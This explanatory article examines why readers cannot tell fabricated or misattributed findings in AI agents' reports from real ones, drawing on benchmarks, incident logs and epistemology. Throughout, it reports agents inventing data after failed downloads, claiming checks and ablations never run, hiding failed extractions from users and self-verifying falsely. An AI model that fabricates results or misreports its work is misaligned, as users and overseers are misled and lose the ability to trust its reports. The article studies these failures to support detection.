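# Why readers cannot reliably tell fabricated AI analyses from real ones

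## What a fabricated finding is and how AI systems come to report one

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. In the past few years, developers have connected these models to tools, so that a model can open a file, write and run a program, and use the output to choose its next step. A model that works this way is called an agent. People now give agents entire analyses to do. They upload a spreadsheet, a folder of interviews or the output of a simulation, and minutes or hours later receive a written report with percentages, comparisons and conclusions.

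Most readers see only the report. The programs the agent ran, the files it opened and the errors it encountered are in a folder that few people look into. Often every result in the report comes from the work recorded there, but researchers who went through such folders in 2025 and 2026 found reports of experiments that never ran, gaps in the data that an agent had filled with guesses, and real numbers attached to the wrong experiment.

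### One sentence, three histories

Suppose a manager at an online shop asks an AI system to analyse 2,000 customer comments, 500 of them from customers who cancelled. The report includes the sentence "34% of cancellations mention late delivery." The system could have produced that sentence in at least three ways.

If the finding is real, the system picked out the 500 comments from customers who cancelled, checked each one for a mention of late delivery, and counted 170 that had one, or 34%.

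Or the program skipped the step that picks out cancellations. It counted mentions of late delivery in all 2,000 comments and found 680, or 34%. Among the 500 cancellations, only 95 comments mention late delivery, or 19%. The 34% comes from a real count, but it is wrong for cancellations, which are what the manager cares about.

The system may instead have counted nothing. The upload may have failed, or the system may have opened only the first few dozen comments, found several complaints about late parcels, and started writing. A figure of 34% is about what one would expect in a sentence reporting such complaints.

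The manager reads the same six words in every case. The uncounted figure of 34% could happen to be correct, but the analysis still never took place. A careful count can also give a wrong figure if the program misses comments such as "my parcel never came". A human analyst could have produced any of these versions too. So whether an AI wrote a text, whether a claim in it is true, and whether the reported analysis took place are separate questions.

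*From FAIR to AWARE* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026) includes a log of 28 incidents from four AI systems that their group, centred on a German polar and marine research institute, had built and operated. In one incident, a system answering a question about an inland city gave the city's distance from the coast as about 392 kilometres, although the data supplied to the system contained no such distance. The figure was roughly right, presumably because the model had learned enough geography in training, but nothing in the answer distinguished it from the numbers that did come from data.

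### The terms

An *analytic finding* is a statement presented as the result of examining data or other material. It can be a number, as in the 34% sentence, a comparison ("older customers complain more about the website"), a cause ("the outage caused the drop in sales") or a theme.

A *fabricated finding* is one whose reported analysis never took place, or whose value no analysis produced. A *misattributed finding* has a value that an analysis did produce, but for a different experiment, subset, measure or run than the one named. Both are *unsupported findings*. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction for numbers in papers written by AI agents, because a search of the agent's files will often fail to find an invented number but will find a misattributed one, which seems to confirm it.

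Neither term covers ordinary mistakes. Kuznetsov and colleagues open with a case from another group's evaluation, in which an agent analysed the water balance of large river basins but didn't correct for the share of each grid cell that is land. The resulting figure came within a few per cent of the right values and looked fine. This was an ordinary mistake, because the agent did run the analysis, though badly. If it had also written that it applied the correction, that statement would have been unsupported.

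The *trace* is everything an AI system's work leaves behind apart from the report, including logs, code and intermediate files. *Provenance* is the narrower record of the data, steps and run that produced one particular value. If the manager's system counted the wrong comments, the trace contains the number 34, and that number's provenance leads back to all 2,000 comments. The number has no provenance if the system counted nothing, even if the trace is large.

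A *confabulated explanation* is a plausible but false account of how a result was produced. If asked where the 34% came from, the system may reply that it sorted the comments by topic and divided one count by another, even if it did neither. The term comes from neurology, where it describes patients with memory damage who fill the gaps with false memories they believe. It does not imply an intent to deceive. That makes it useful here, because intent is hard to establish in a language model and the reader's problem is the same without it. The reasoning text that many models print before an answer can also be unfaithful to how the model reached that answer.

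One system in the incident log swapped latitude and longitude when looking up local wildlife for more than two years, so its species lists came from the wrong part of the planet. The list for an inland garden included a deep-sea fish, which the language model explained as a sign that the sea was near. Kuznetsov and colleagues note that casual readers repeatedly failed to spot the problem in answers like this one.

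People commonly call much of this "hallucination". The word is too broad here because it also covers wrong birth dates and invented court cases, which involve no reported analysis. It is also too narrow, because people tend to keep it for things that are false and made up from nothing, which excludes both the 34% from the wrong comments and the 392 kilometres. Specialists do not use it uniformly either. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 800 runs of research agents, uses "result hallucination" only for made-up metrics, tables and charts. It has other labels for invented citations and for claims that no code or log supports.

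### Sensitivity and response bias

A researcher can test how well people spot unsupported findings by showing them a mix of real and unsupported ones and asking which are which. The share of unsupported findings they catch is a poor measure on its own, because a reader who rejects everything would catch them all.

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, gets round this with two counts. A *hit* is an unsupported finding that the reader flags. A *false alarm* is a real finding that the reader flags. *Sensitivity* is how well the reader separates the unsupported findings from the real ones, and *response bias* is the reader's general readiness to accept or reject, whatever the item. The usual formulas are

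d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

where z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of the normal curve, in standard deviations. The first quantity, d′, measures sensitivity, and a value of 0 means that the reader cannot tell the items apart at all. The second, c, measures bias. It is positive for readers who are slow to flag and negative for readers who are quick to. Here are three imaginary readers, each of whom judged 100 unsupported and 100 real findings:

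| Reader | Hits (of 100 unsupported) | False alarms (of 100 real) | Sensitivity, d′ | Bias, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 31 | 7 | 1.0 | +1.0 |
| Suspicious | 93 | 69 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Indiscriminate | 80 | 80 | 0.0 | −0.8 |

The suspicious reader catches three times as many unsupported findings as the trusting reader but is no better at telling them from supported ones. Both judge 124 of the 200 items correctly. A warning label that made trusting readers suspicious would look very successful to anyone who counted only the unsupported findings caught. The indiscriminate reader also catches many of them, but does no better than chance overall.

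Bias matters more when unsupported findings are rare. Suppose a report has 100 findings, of which 10 are unsupported. The suspicious reader flags about 71 findings, 9 of them correctly. The trusting reader flags about 9, 3 of them correctly. Neither result is much use to a manager making a decision, and only higher sensitivity would improve both. Some experimenters ask people to pick out the true items instead, so a "hit" means accepting something true. The same arithmetic applies, but hit rates from the two designs are not comparable.

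### How unsupported findings arise

When an agent writes its report, the model works from its context, which is the text available to it at that moment, including the request, its earlier plan, and any program output. If the context contains a count of 170 out of 500, the model will most likely copy it. If there is no count, the model can still write a number that fits the sentence, because generating text does not require running a computation first.

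The simplest cause of a fabricated finding is a missing input. Fei and colleagues describe an agent assigned to do a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier trials. The trials measured how much weight animals gained at different doses. To pool them, the agent needed the average gain in each group so that it could calculate Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by their common standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. For one source, the tool that read web pages reported that the numbers were in tables stored as images, which it could not read, and that it would not estimate them.

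The agent estimated them anyway. In its program, it assumed a baseline gain of about 2,800 grams for the untreated group and worked out the other averages from that figure and from partial descriptions in the text. The program then correctly applied the standard formulas and reported an effect of −2.55 at the 15% dose, with a *p*-value of 0.047, just under the conventional threshold for significance. A reader would see an effect size to two decimals and a *p*-value to three, both correctly calculated from partly invented data. Fei and colleagues call the case borderline because some groups had genuine values and the agent's code labelled the step a reconstruction. That is fair to the agent, but the dose-response conclusion still depended on the invented values.

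The Earth-science log records several similar cases. In one session, the extraction of climate data failed and the table of variables arrived empty. The system still wrote a fluent final answer without any climate-model data, and it didn't tell the user. In another, every route to an archive led to a paywall, and the agent made up the data it could not download. When downloads failed, agents also filled variables named like climate-model output with random numbers. The group's software now stops any program that does this and has since caught real attempts.

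Sometimes the model receives no sign that a step has failed. A software update broke one system's literature search, and the search component reported each crash as "no relevant documents found". The log records 28 identical errors. If the upload of the manager's 2,000 comments came through empty without raising an error, the model would likewise receive no sign that they were missing.

A request for further analysis creates a different pressure. Suppose a reader of the first draft asks whether the 34% also holds for long-standing customers. Answering properly takes another round of work, while writing that it does takes none. The design of an automated research system can create the same situation. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts from a published paper and tries to improve on it. The system runs its experiments first,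 ending with ablation studies, which remove one part of a method to see what that part contributed. A separate writing phase then drafts a paper from the results, reviews the draft and revises it. If criticism during that phase calls for another ablation, the experiments are already over, and the easiest response is to write up a result without running the ablation. The report lists the difficulty of detecting fabricated descriptions among the risks encountered while developing the system.

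An AI system can report a fabricated analysis that no one asked for. Readers of research papers expect a robustness check, a second analysis that tests whether the first one holds up, and one agent in the study by Fei and colleagues reported a check it had not done. Its task was to compare two historical texts, one stressing environment and the other heredity. The report described a catalogue of 30 passages from the first text and 14 from the second as a cross-check on the main scoring. The agent's code contains no catalogue, only 21 features that the agent had scored itself. An automated grader gave the run full marks.

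Agents also report computations they never ran when no data is missing and no critic is involved. Another agent in the same study examined how much energy small neural networks use. According to its report, removing half the connections of one network reduced the energy to about 596 picojoules. The results file lists 1,191.4 picojoules for that network, the same as before the removal. The agent had halved the number when writing the report, assuming that the hardware would skip the missing connections. In 60.5% of the 800 runs, agents made at least one claim of this general type, which no code or log could account for. Fei and colleagues attribute this to agents writing up the work they meant to do. This seems plausible, since the plan is in the agent's context when it starts writing, and a plan reads much like a methods section in a different tense.

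An agent's own checks may not catch its errors. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings each. The program that launched the experiments included these families at only one setting. The agent then wrote a second program to confirm that everything had run, but took the list of expected experiments from the launcher instead of the plan. The second program reported 41 out of 41 experiments complete, although four planned experiments had never been scheduled, and the agent relied on that count in its later reviews.

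Misattributed findings arise when an agent picks the wrong result as it writes. A long run can leave thousands of result entries, many with similar values for different things, and the agent may take a number from the wrong random seed, the wrong portion of the data or the wrong model. In the sample that Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled by hand, about four in five of the unsupported numbers were misattributed.

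Ordinary software can also cause the mix-up before the language model reads anything. One of the Earth-science systems labeled downloaded files by variable, years and region, but not by month. When a later request asked for the whole year, the system returned a file that covered only June to August, and this file became the baseline for comparing several climate models. The message about the stored file also left out the months, so the agent could not have detected the problem from what it read. For about fourteen months, another system answered questions about the Western Hemisphere with temperatures from near the prime meridian, because of a mix-up over longitude formats that never caused a crash.

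### How often it happens

Kuznetsov and colleagues warn against inferring rates from their log, because it is a collection of things that went wrong, not a sample. Rates have to come from benchmarks, and the most demanding recent one is *Into the Unknown*. Lee and colleagues asked scientists, nearly all of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, for unpublished follow-ups to their own papers, and collected 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. Nine agents attempted each problem with no time limit and submitted a paper, the code and the logs. The instructions required every number in the paper to trace back to a log entry.

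Of the 135 submissions, 21 passed the integrity check. The table shows each agent's results and two of the violations that Lee and colleagues recorded.

| Agent (15 submissions each) | Passed integrity check | Numbers contradict the records | Claims of work never completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Claude-Opus-5.5 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Claude-Opus-4.8 | 0 | 12 | 9 |
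| Claude-Fable-5 | 0 | 13 | 9 |
| Claude-Opus-5 | 0 | 14 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 0 | 13 | 9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Kimi-K3 | 0 | 14 | 12 |

A single violation anywhere in a submission was enough to fail it, so the 114 failures should not be read as 114 papers full of invented data. The most common violation, found in 90 submissions, was a mismatch between the paper and its code, which can be just a wrongly described setting. False claims of completed work appeared in 68 submissions, half of the total, while only two presented hard-coded values as computed results. These figures count papers, and each paper contains many findings, so they do not give the odds that any one sentence is unsupported. They also come from problems far harder than counting complaints about parcels.

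These verdicts came from an AI judge, GPT-6-Astra, which is also the model at the top of the table. It assessed each submission four times, and a criterion counted as met only if at least three of the four assessments agreed. Lee and colleagues compared the grading with the scientists' opinions, and the two agreed in all 41 instances on whether a paper had met its research goal. But they did not ask the scientists to check whether the reported work had been done, so this agreement is little evidence that the integrity verdicts are accurate. Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 of the submissions with a model from a different company, which ranked the companies' agents in the same order but passed twice as many submissions. The ranking therefore seems more reliable than the figure of 21, though 30 submissions is a small sample for either conclusion.

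Human inspection of somewhat older systems also shows a wide spread. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents write 39 computer-science papers each, and two of the researchers checked every paper against its files. They found results or settings that did not match the files in 5% of the papers by Codex (running GPT-5.4), 31% of those by Claude Code (Opus 4.6) and 77% of those by Kimi Code (K2.5). Kimi Code sometimes reported comparisons with methods it had never run. Zhang and colleagues link this to its short working time, about 4 hours per paper against 13 for Claude Code. Working time can't be the full explanation, because Codex took only 7 hours and had the fewest papers with mismatches. The number of experiments an agent planned, and then had to carry out, may matter more. Kimi Code planned 13 per paper on average and Codex fewer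 than 6.

Outright invention seems to vary most between systems. In the study by Fei and colleagues, made-up results appeared in 3 of 100 runs for the best two systems and in 36 of 100 for the worst. The judge was again an AI, but its labels agreed fairly well with those of human experts on a sample of 50 runs. Claims without backing in the code or logs were about equally common in all eight systems, and the study concluded that stronger models were unlikely to eliminate them. The table above gives some reason to doubt that. Claude-Opus-4.8, one of the best two systems in the study, falsely claimed completed work in 9 of its 15 submissions to *Into the Unknown*, against 2 for Claude-Opus-5.5 and 1 for GPT-6-Astra. It would help the manager with the 34% figure to know which system wrote the report, but that is not always possible to find out once someone has pasted the sentence into a slide.

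## Why the wording of a finding says little about whether the analysis was done

The manager saw none of the system's work, so once the sentence about late delivery is on a slide, they can only infer from its wording whether the analysis was done. The 34% figure is specific, the sentence is clear, and late parcels are the sort of thing that annoys customers.

Each of these features can be evidence that the count took place only if it occurs more often with real findings than with unsupported ones. The bigger the difference, the stronger the evidence. A clear sentence, for example, is no evidence of a count if AI systems write equally clear sentences about counts they never made.

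### How far a convincing finding should move belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, puts a number on this. It is simplest with odds, which are the chance that something is so divided by the chance that it is not. A finding with an 80% chance of being real has odds of 4 to 1. The rule is

odds after seeing the sign = odds before × likelihood ratio

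likelihood ratio = (share of real findings with the sign) ÷ (share of unsupported findings with the sign)

Suppose, using invented figures, that 80% of an AI system's findings are real, and that a reader finds 95% of the real ones and 85% of the unsupported ones convincing. The likelihood ratio is 95 ÷ 85, or about 1.12, so the odds that a convincing finding is real are about 4.5:1, up from 4:1. The reader's confidence should rise from 80% to about 82%.

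Now suppose someone checks each finding, perhaps by recounting some of the comments, and 92% of real findings pass but only 10% of unsupported ones do. A real finding is then 9.2 times as likely to pass as an unsupported one. For a finding that passes, the odds that it is real rise to nearly 37 to 1, and confidence in it should rise to about 97%. The table shows the same arithmetic for 1,000 findings.

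| What happened | Real findings (800) | Unsupported findings (200) | Share of these that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader is convinced | 760 | 170 | 82% |
| Reader is not convinced | 40 | 30 | 57% |
| Finding passes the check | 736 | 20 | 97% |
| Finding fails the check | 64 | 180 | 26% |

The check passes slightly fewer real findings than the reader does. It is better only because it passes 20 unsupported findings, while the reader accepts 170. The reader's doubt is more informative than the reader's confidence, since a finding the reader doubts has only a 57% chance of being real. But the reader doubts just 70 of the 1,000 findings and accepts most of the unsupported ones.

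### What training for plausibility does to the ratio

How strongly a convincing finding suggests that the analysis was done has always depended on how often real analyses produce convincing findings and how often such findings appear with no analysis behind them. Kamitani and Shirakawa argue in *Phantom Evidence* (2026) that generative AI changes the second rate. Genuine results have always tended to look convincing, so the first rate is already near 100% and has little room to rise. The value of a convincing finding as evidence therefore depends almost entirely on the second.

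Developers train a language model to continue text as people would have written it, and then usually to give answers that people rate highly. Both steps reward output that people find plausible, and neither penalises a plausible sentence about an analysis that never took place unless the training also includes some check against the facts. As a model improves by this standard, its findings become more convincing, including the unsupported ones. If the 85% in the illustration rises to 95%, the likelihood ratio is 1 and a convinced reader should stay at 80%.

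Kamitani and Shirakawa use the term "phantom evidence" for the gap between how much evidence an observer thinks a convincing output provides and how much it does provide. In their running example, the observer assumes that such a convincing output would occur by chance once in a million times. The true rate is one in 50, because the system's output is concentrated on things that look right, so the observer overestimates the likelihood ratio by a factor of 20,000. Something similar could happen with the customer comments. A model that has learned from many such reports could well produce a finding about late delivery, with a figure somewhere around a third, without opening the file. A result that fits the business this well can still seem unlikely to be luck, because there are dozens of things customers might complain about and a hundred possible percentages.

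Polishing a report doesn't help. Information about the customers reaches the manager through a chain: what customers experienced, the file of comments, the report, and finally the manager's impression of the report. If each link depends only on the one before it, a theorem called the data-processing inequality applies:

I(customers; file) ≥ I(customers; report) ≥ I(customers; impression)

Here I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It can stay the same or shrink along the chain, but it can't grow. A clearer chart or a better-organised paragraph may keep information from getting lost on the way to the reader, but it adds none. A second AI that grades the report without seeing anything else adds none either. If the upload failed and the system wrote its findings anyway, nothing from the file entered the report. The finding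 might still be correct, because the model may have learned the relevant facts in training. That is presumably why the inland city's distance from the coast was roughly right.

Nor does a long list of convincing findings add up as one might hope. Independent pieces of evidence multiply, so ten signs with a ratio of 1.12 each would give about 3. Findings from the same model and the same run are not independent, though. Kamitani and Shirakawa give a formula for the simplest case, in which n results all share the same correlation ρ with one another:

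effective number of results = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of only 0.1, no number of results can be worth more than ten independent ones.

Their worked example comes from their own field, neuroscience, where researchers try to reconstruct what a person is looking at from recordings of brain activity. Some of these systems use an image generator that fills in photorealistic detail whatever the recording contains. Suppose 95% of genuine reconstructions look realistic and so do 90% of spurious ones. Realism then has a likelihood ratio of 1.06. The same image can give much stronger evidence if evaluators instead test whether it picks out the right picture from 100 candidates. A genuine reconstruction might pass that test 90% of the time and a spurious one 1% of the time, for a ratio of 90.

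These percentages are assumptions too. *Phantom Evidence* is a theoretical argument and does not measure how often readers find fabricated and real analyses convincing. Kamitani and Shirakawa also accept that the argument weakens wherever checking is easy, as with a formal proof that a computer can verify. They recommend measuring the second share directly with negative controls, which means running the whole procedure where there is nothing to find.

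Kamitani and Shirakawa argue that as models improve, what they write will more often be true only as far as training rewards truth by a test that a good appearance cannot pass. A better system may well fabricate less, as the spread between agents in *Into the Unknown* suggests. Its readers can then reasonably start from a 95% chance that an analysis was done, instead of 80%, but this does not help them spot the remaining 5%.

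### An audit with and without the trace

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much an auditor gains from seeing the trace. They worked with two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which take a research task in machine learning and return a finished paper. The audit covered four faults:

- *Inappropriate benchmark selection* means testing a method on conveniently easy datasets.
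- *Data leakage* means letting the test material into the training.
- *Metric misuse* means choosing a measure of success because it flatters the result.
- *Post-hoc selection* means trying many variants on the test data and reporting only the best.

For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half with the fault and half without. Some faults rarely or never occurred naturally, so they inserted those by hand. To insert leakage, they changed the code so that the training data included the test set, and edited the logs to match.

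The auditor was an AI model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. It received the task description, a set of rules for recognising the fault, and the paper. In a second condition, it also received the logs and code. In both conditions, it answered yes or no to whether the fault was present and explained its answer. Its verdicts were correct 51.4% of the time with the paper alone, about the same as random guessing, and 74.0% of the time when it also had the logs and code. The table shows the share of faulty projects the auditor caught, its false alarm rate, and the ratio of the first to the second.

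| Fault | Paper alone: caught / false alarms | Ratio | With logs and code: caught / false alarms | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark selection | 67% / 52% | 1.3 | 87% / 42% | 2.1 |
| Data leakage | 47% / 56% | 0.8 | 83% / 22% | 3.8 |
| Metric misuse | 42% / 44% | 1.0 | 76% / 29% | 2.6 |
| Post-hoc selection | 32% / 25% | 1.3 | 67% / 27% | 2.5 |
| Overall | 47.0% / 44.3% | 1.06 | 78.3% / 30.0% | 2.6 |

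For leakage, the auditor with only the paper flagged sound projects more often than faulty ones. Its overall sensitivity, d′, was about 0.1 with only the paper and 1.3 with the trace. If one project in five has a fault, a "yes" from the auditor with only the paper should raise the estimated probability of a fault from 20% to 21%, while a "yes" from the auditor with the trace should raise it to about 39%. The trace helps a great deal, but the auditor that has it flags three in ten sound projects, so its flags still need checking.

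A paper that presents one successful variant looks the same whether the system tried one or fifty, but the logs list them all. Readers also need the code to check for leakage, which depends on the few lines that split the data, because a paper will normally state that the split was proper whether or not it was.

The result concerns an AI auditor rather than a human reader. Experiments in which experts choose between real and altered abstracts come closer to the reader's situation. The faults were also poor methods in analyses that did take place, so the 51% does not measure how well anyone detects fabricated findings.

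The faults added by hand raise another difficulty. For leakage, Luo and colleagues describe altering the code and the logs, but they don't mention altering the paper. If they left the papers unchanged, the auditor had nothing to find in them and could only score near chance. This is less of a concern for faults that arose naturally, but the scores from the paper alone were low for every fault, the highest being 57.5% for benchmark selection. A stronger model than Gemini 2.5 Flash would probably do better with the logs, but it could do better with the paper only if the paper contained signs that Gemini missed.

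Another experiment in the same study comes closer to unsupported findings. Luo and colleagues gave the two systems a dataset with 20% or 30% of the test labels secretly flipped, so no method should legitimately score much above 80% or 70%, respectively. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97.48% in a fourth. It had sometimes used only part of the dataset or made up its own, but had not accessed the test labels. The final paper did not always disclose these changes to the data, and when it didn't, the scores were misattributed findings.

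The experimenters could tell that 100% accuracy was impossible because they had flipped some of the labels themselves. Anyone else would have seen it as a very good result. In one run, Agent Laboratory also invented a dataset, according to its logs to speed up prototyping, and reported an accuracy of 66%. This was below the 70% ceiling, so even a reader who knew about the flipped labels would have had no reason to question it.

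### The same problem with human experts

*Experts* (Goldman, 2001), a philosophical paper on how laypeople can decide which experts to trust, describes a listener sitting in a parked car with closed eyes while someone nearby calls out the make and colour of each passing car. It seems reasonable for the listener to believe the descriptions. The listener then looks and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. The descriptions are as fluent and specific as before, but the listener no longer has a reason to accept them.

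Hardwig (1985) observes in *Epistemic Dependence* that most people believe smoking causes cancer without having seen the evidence. They could not do the research themselves or assess it if someone showed it to them, and they might not even understand it. Hardwig argues that their belief can still be rational, because they may have good reason to think that the expert has good reasons. The expert has those reasons because he or she carried out the necessary inquiry, but readers of an AI system's report cannot be sure that the system did so.

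Hardwig did not think laypeople could settle that doubt by questioning the expert. They might spot a few obvious quacks, but they would generally need to know what doctors know to confirm a suspicion about a doctor. He also held that a layperson's reasons for trusting an expert are evidence that the expert knows about the claim, but not evidence for the claim itself. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, a reply to Hardwig, disputes this and counts a good reason to trust the expert as evidence for the claim. Bayes' rule favours the reply, because an expert's statement is evidence whenever the expert is more likely to make it if it is true than if it is false. On either view, the layperson's belief is only as well supported as the grounds for thinking that somebody did the work.

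Goldman was more hopeful and looked for evidence a novice can use when two experts disagree. He distinguished *esoteric* statements, whose truth a novice cannot judge, from *exoteric* ones, which a novice can check. Experts argue largely in esoteric statements, so the novice often has to judge their performance instead. An expert who answers every objection, while the opponent answers none, may well know more. Quick, smooth replies may also suggest mastery, but Goldman considered them much weaker evidence, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too. They must be weaker evidence still from a language model, which replies quickly and smoothly whether or not it has run an analysis.

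Agreement from further experts can also mislead. Suppose expert X makes a claim H and expert Y then agrees. The likelihood ratio for both opinions together is

[P(X agrees with H | H true) ÷ P(X agrees with H | H false)] × [P(Y agrees | X agrees, H true) ÷ P(Y agrees | X agrees, H false)]

If expert Y is just as likely to follow expert X when a hypothesis is false as when it is true, Y's agreement adds no evidence for it. Goldman calls such a Y a non-discriminating reflector. In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that the principle Goldman draws from this is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument needs an illegitimate assumption. Even if the principle fails for human experts, the description fits a second AI that reads only the first one's report and approves it. The report has the same wording whether or not the first AI did the analysis, so the second AI is equally likely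 to approve it in both cases.

Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best source of evidence. His example is a prediction that there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. Most people can't judge that prediction today, but anyone in Santa Fe will be able to check it on the day by looking up. A forecaster who is repeatedly right about such events earns the trust of people who know no astronomy, and AI systems that make forecasts can earn it the same way. A finding about last year's cancellations can't be checked by waiting. Unless someone counts the comments again, the manager could use the system for years without learning how often it was right. Published tests can supply a kind of track record. The manager can use them to make an initial estimate of how likely a finding is to be unsupported, but not to identify which findings in this report are.

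*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes two broad ways to decide whom to believe: assessing the issue oneself or assessing the reliability of the people who testify. An AI analysis can offer a third way that human experts seldom provide, because the system's work may leave a detailed trace that others can inspect.

### Clues in the numbers

A reader can sometimes catch an unsupported finding with arithmetic. Suppose a report states that 20 customers rated a website with whole numbers from 1 to 5 and that the average was 3.47. That average is impossible because the 20 ratings must add up to a whole number, and a total of 69 gives 3.45 while a total of 70 gives 3.50.

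Brown and Heathers (2016) turned this observation into a general check in *The GRIM test*, short for "granularity-related inconsistency of means". If N whole-number answers have an average of M, reported to two decimals, their total must lie between (M − 0.005) × N and (M + 0.005) × N. For an average of 3.47 from 20 answers, that is between 69.3 and 69.5. No whole number lies in this range, so the average is impossible. With 20 answers, only 20 of the 100 possible two-digit endings can occur, so the test will catch about four in five averages invented without regard to the arithmetic.

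The test also works for percentages. If the manager's report had given the share of the 500 cancellations as 34.1%, that figure would have been wrong, because 170 comments make 34.0% and 171 make 34.2%. The whole-number figure of 34% passes, as does every whole percentage of 500.

Brown and Heathers tried the test on 260 recent articles from leading psychology journals. They set aside 189, mainly because these had nothing to test or had samples too large for the method. Of the remaining 71 articles, 36 contained at least one impossible value. They requested the data behind the 21 most worrying articles, received data or an explanation for nine, and confirmed reporting errors in all nine. The causes included misstated sample sizes and a spreadsheet formula that took in the wrong cells. They could not rule out manipulation in the articles for which they received nothing, but people who had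 really run their studies had evidently reported many impossible numbers.

The audit by Luo and colleagues contains a small numerical inconsistency. With logs and code, their auditor caught 83 of the 100 projects with leakage and wrongly flagged 22 of the 100 without it. That makes 161 correct verdicts out of 200, or 80.5%, but the reported accuracy is 80.0%. A typing slip would explain the difference, which is no reason to think that the audit never took place.

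A result can also appear to fail the GRIM test because the tester made a mistake. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes a dispute in which a critic treated participants' scores as single whole-number ratings, when each was an average of two or three ratings. Some of the seemingly impossible averages became possible once the calculation allowed for this. The commentary also notes that an average of 3.47 is impossible for 20 whole-number answers but passes automatically for 100, because every two-decimal average of 100 whole numbers is possible. At that size, real and fabricated averages are equally likely to pass, so passing has a likelihood ratio of 1.

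Software can detect subtler patterns. Huang, Peng and Qu (2026), in *TAB-AUDIT*, had GPT-4o write 976 papers on language technology with invented results, and compared their tables with those in 1,012 papers by human researchers. They used a language model to measure how predictable the headings and row labels were, and separately the digits. The headings and labels were similarly predictable in the two groups. The digits differed more, and those in the invented tables were more often unusual for such conventional headings.

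A detector built on this mismatch and other numerical features reached an AUROC of 0.987. This means it would rate an invented paper as more suspicious than a human one 98.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On papers by a newer model, GPT-5.2, its AUROC fell to 0.883. Three doctoral students in computer science who judged 50 of the tables by eye reached 0.66, though three people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

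That is a real clue, though it came more from the digits than from the words. But an AI wrote all the invented tables and people wrote all the real ones, so the detector may partly have learned to tell AI-written tables from human ones. Huang and colleagues had no AI-written tables of genuine results to test this. The difference is crucial for a manager, because the AI wrote the report whether or not it did the analysis. Such clues also may not last. If a developer trains a model against a detector that sees only the output, the model learns to pass it, and Kamitani and Shirakawa note that in the ideal case the detector's likelihood ratio falls to 1.

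Raw data can contain clues that a summary lacks. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) describes AI-generated electrical data that might have passed a statistical comparison with real measurements but was exposed by a check against Ohm's law, which relates voltage, current and resistance. The values fitted the law to within about 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, whereas real measurements would have deviated by around 10⁻³. Noticing this takes the individual measurements and some knowledge of physics, and the reader of a finished report may have neither.

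Consistency tests also miss many of the fabrications found in AI agents' work. In the meta-analysis that Fei and colleagues described, the agent put invented averages through the correct formulas, so the effect size and the *p*-value agreed. An agent that fills an empty variable with random numbers and then analyses them will also report arithmetically possible averages. Misattributed values usually pass too, because they come from genuine calculations. Suppose the manager's system calculated the share of all 2,000 comments that mentioned late delivery, but reported it as a share of the 500 cancellations. If there were 682 mentions, the result to one decimal place would be 34.1%, which is impossible for 500 cancellations, but 680 mentions would give 34.0%, which is possible. Findings about themes and causes often contain no numbers to test. The counts of 30 and 14 passages in the non-existent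 catalogue would pass, because any whole number is a possible count.

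## How well readers do when they are tested

Checking the arithmetic misses most unsupported findings, so the manager has to rely on general judgement. Researchers have tested readers' judgement, but none of the tests quite matches the manager's situation. In many of them, readers judged who wrote a text, and in others they judged whether a claim was true or a method sound. Readers were hardly ever tested on whether somebody had done the analysis.

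### Recognising AI writing

Most people are poor at recognising AI text. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies in which people tried to tell AI-generated text, images or voices from human ones. Seventeen of the studies found no good evidence that people did better than chance, while six found that they did. For text, only 2 of 24 accuracy estimates were clearly above 50%.

That count is a little strict because Ramos based each margin of error on the number of people in the study, regardless of how many texts each person judged. In one study, two raters of application essays recognised the AI-written ones with 97% and 99% accuracy, but the result did not count as clearly above chance because there were only two raters. Ramos also screened only the first 1,200 of 22,541 search results.

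Some people seem able to recognise AI writing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of readers' suspicions in Amazon reviews, cites earlier work in which people who used language models for writing every day identified AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy and could point to the wording that revealed it. In other work it cites, training raised people's accuracy only to about 55%.

Skill at detecting AI text would not help the manager, who already knows that an AI system wrote the report. Even a perfect detector would flag the report whether or not the system had counted anything.

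In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 participants read short news texts and rated authorship and truth separately, using one slider from "machine" to "human" and another from "fake" to "legitimate". On average, they gave human and machine texts nearly the same authorship scores. The evidence for this is weaker than the 2,318 judgments suggest, because about 98% of the texts in the set were machine-written.

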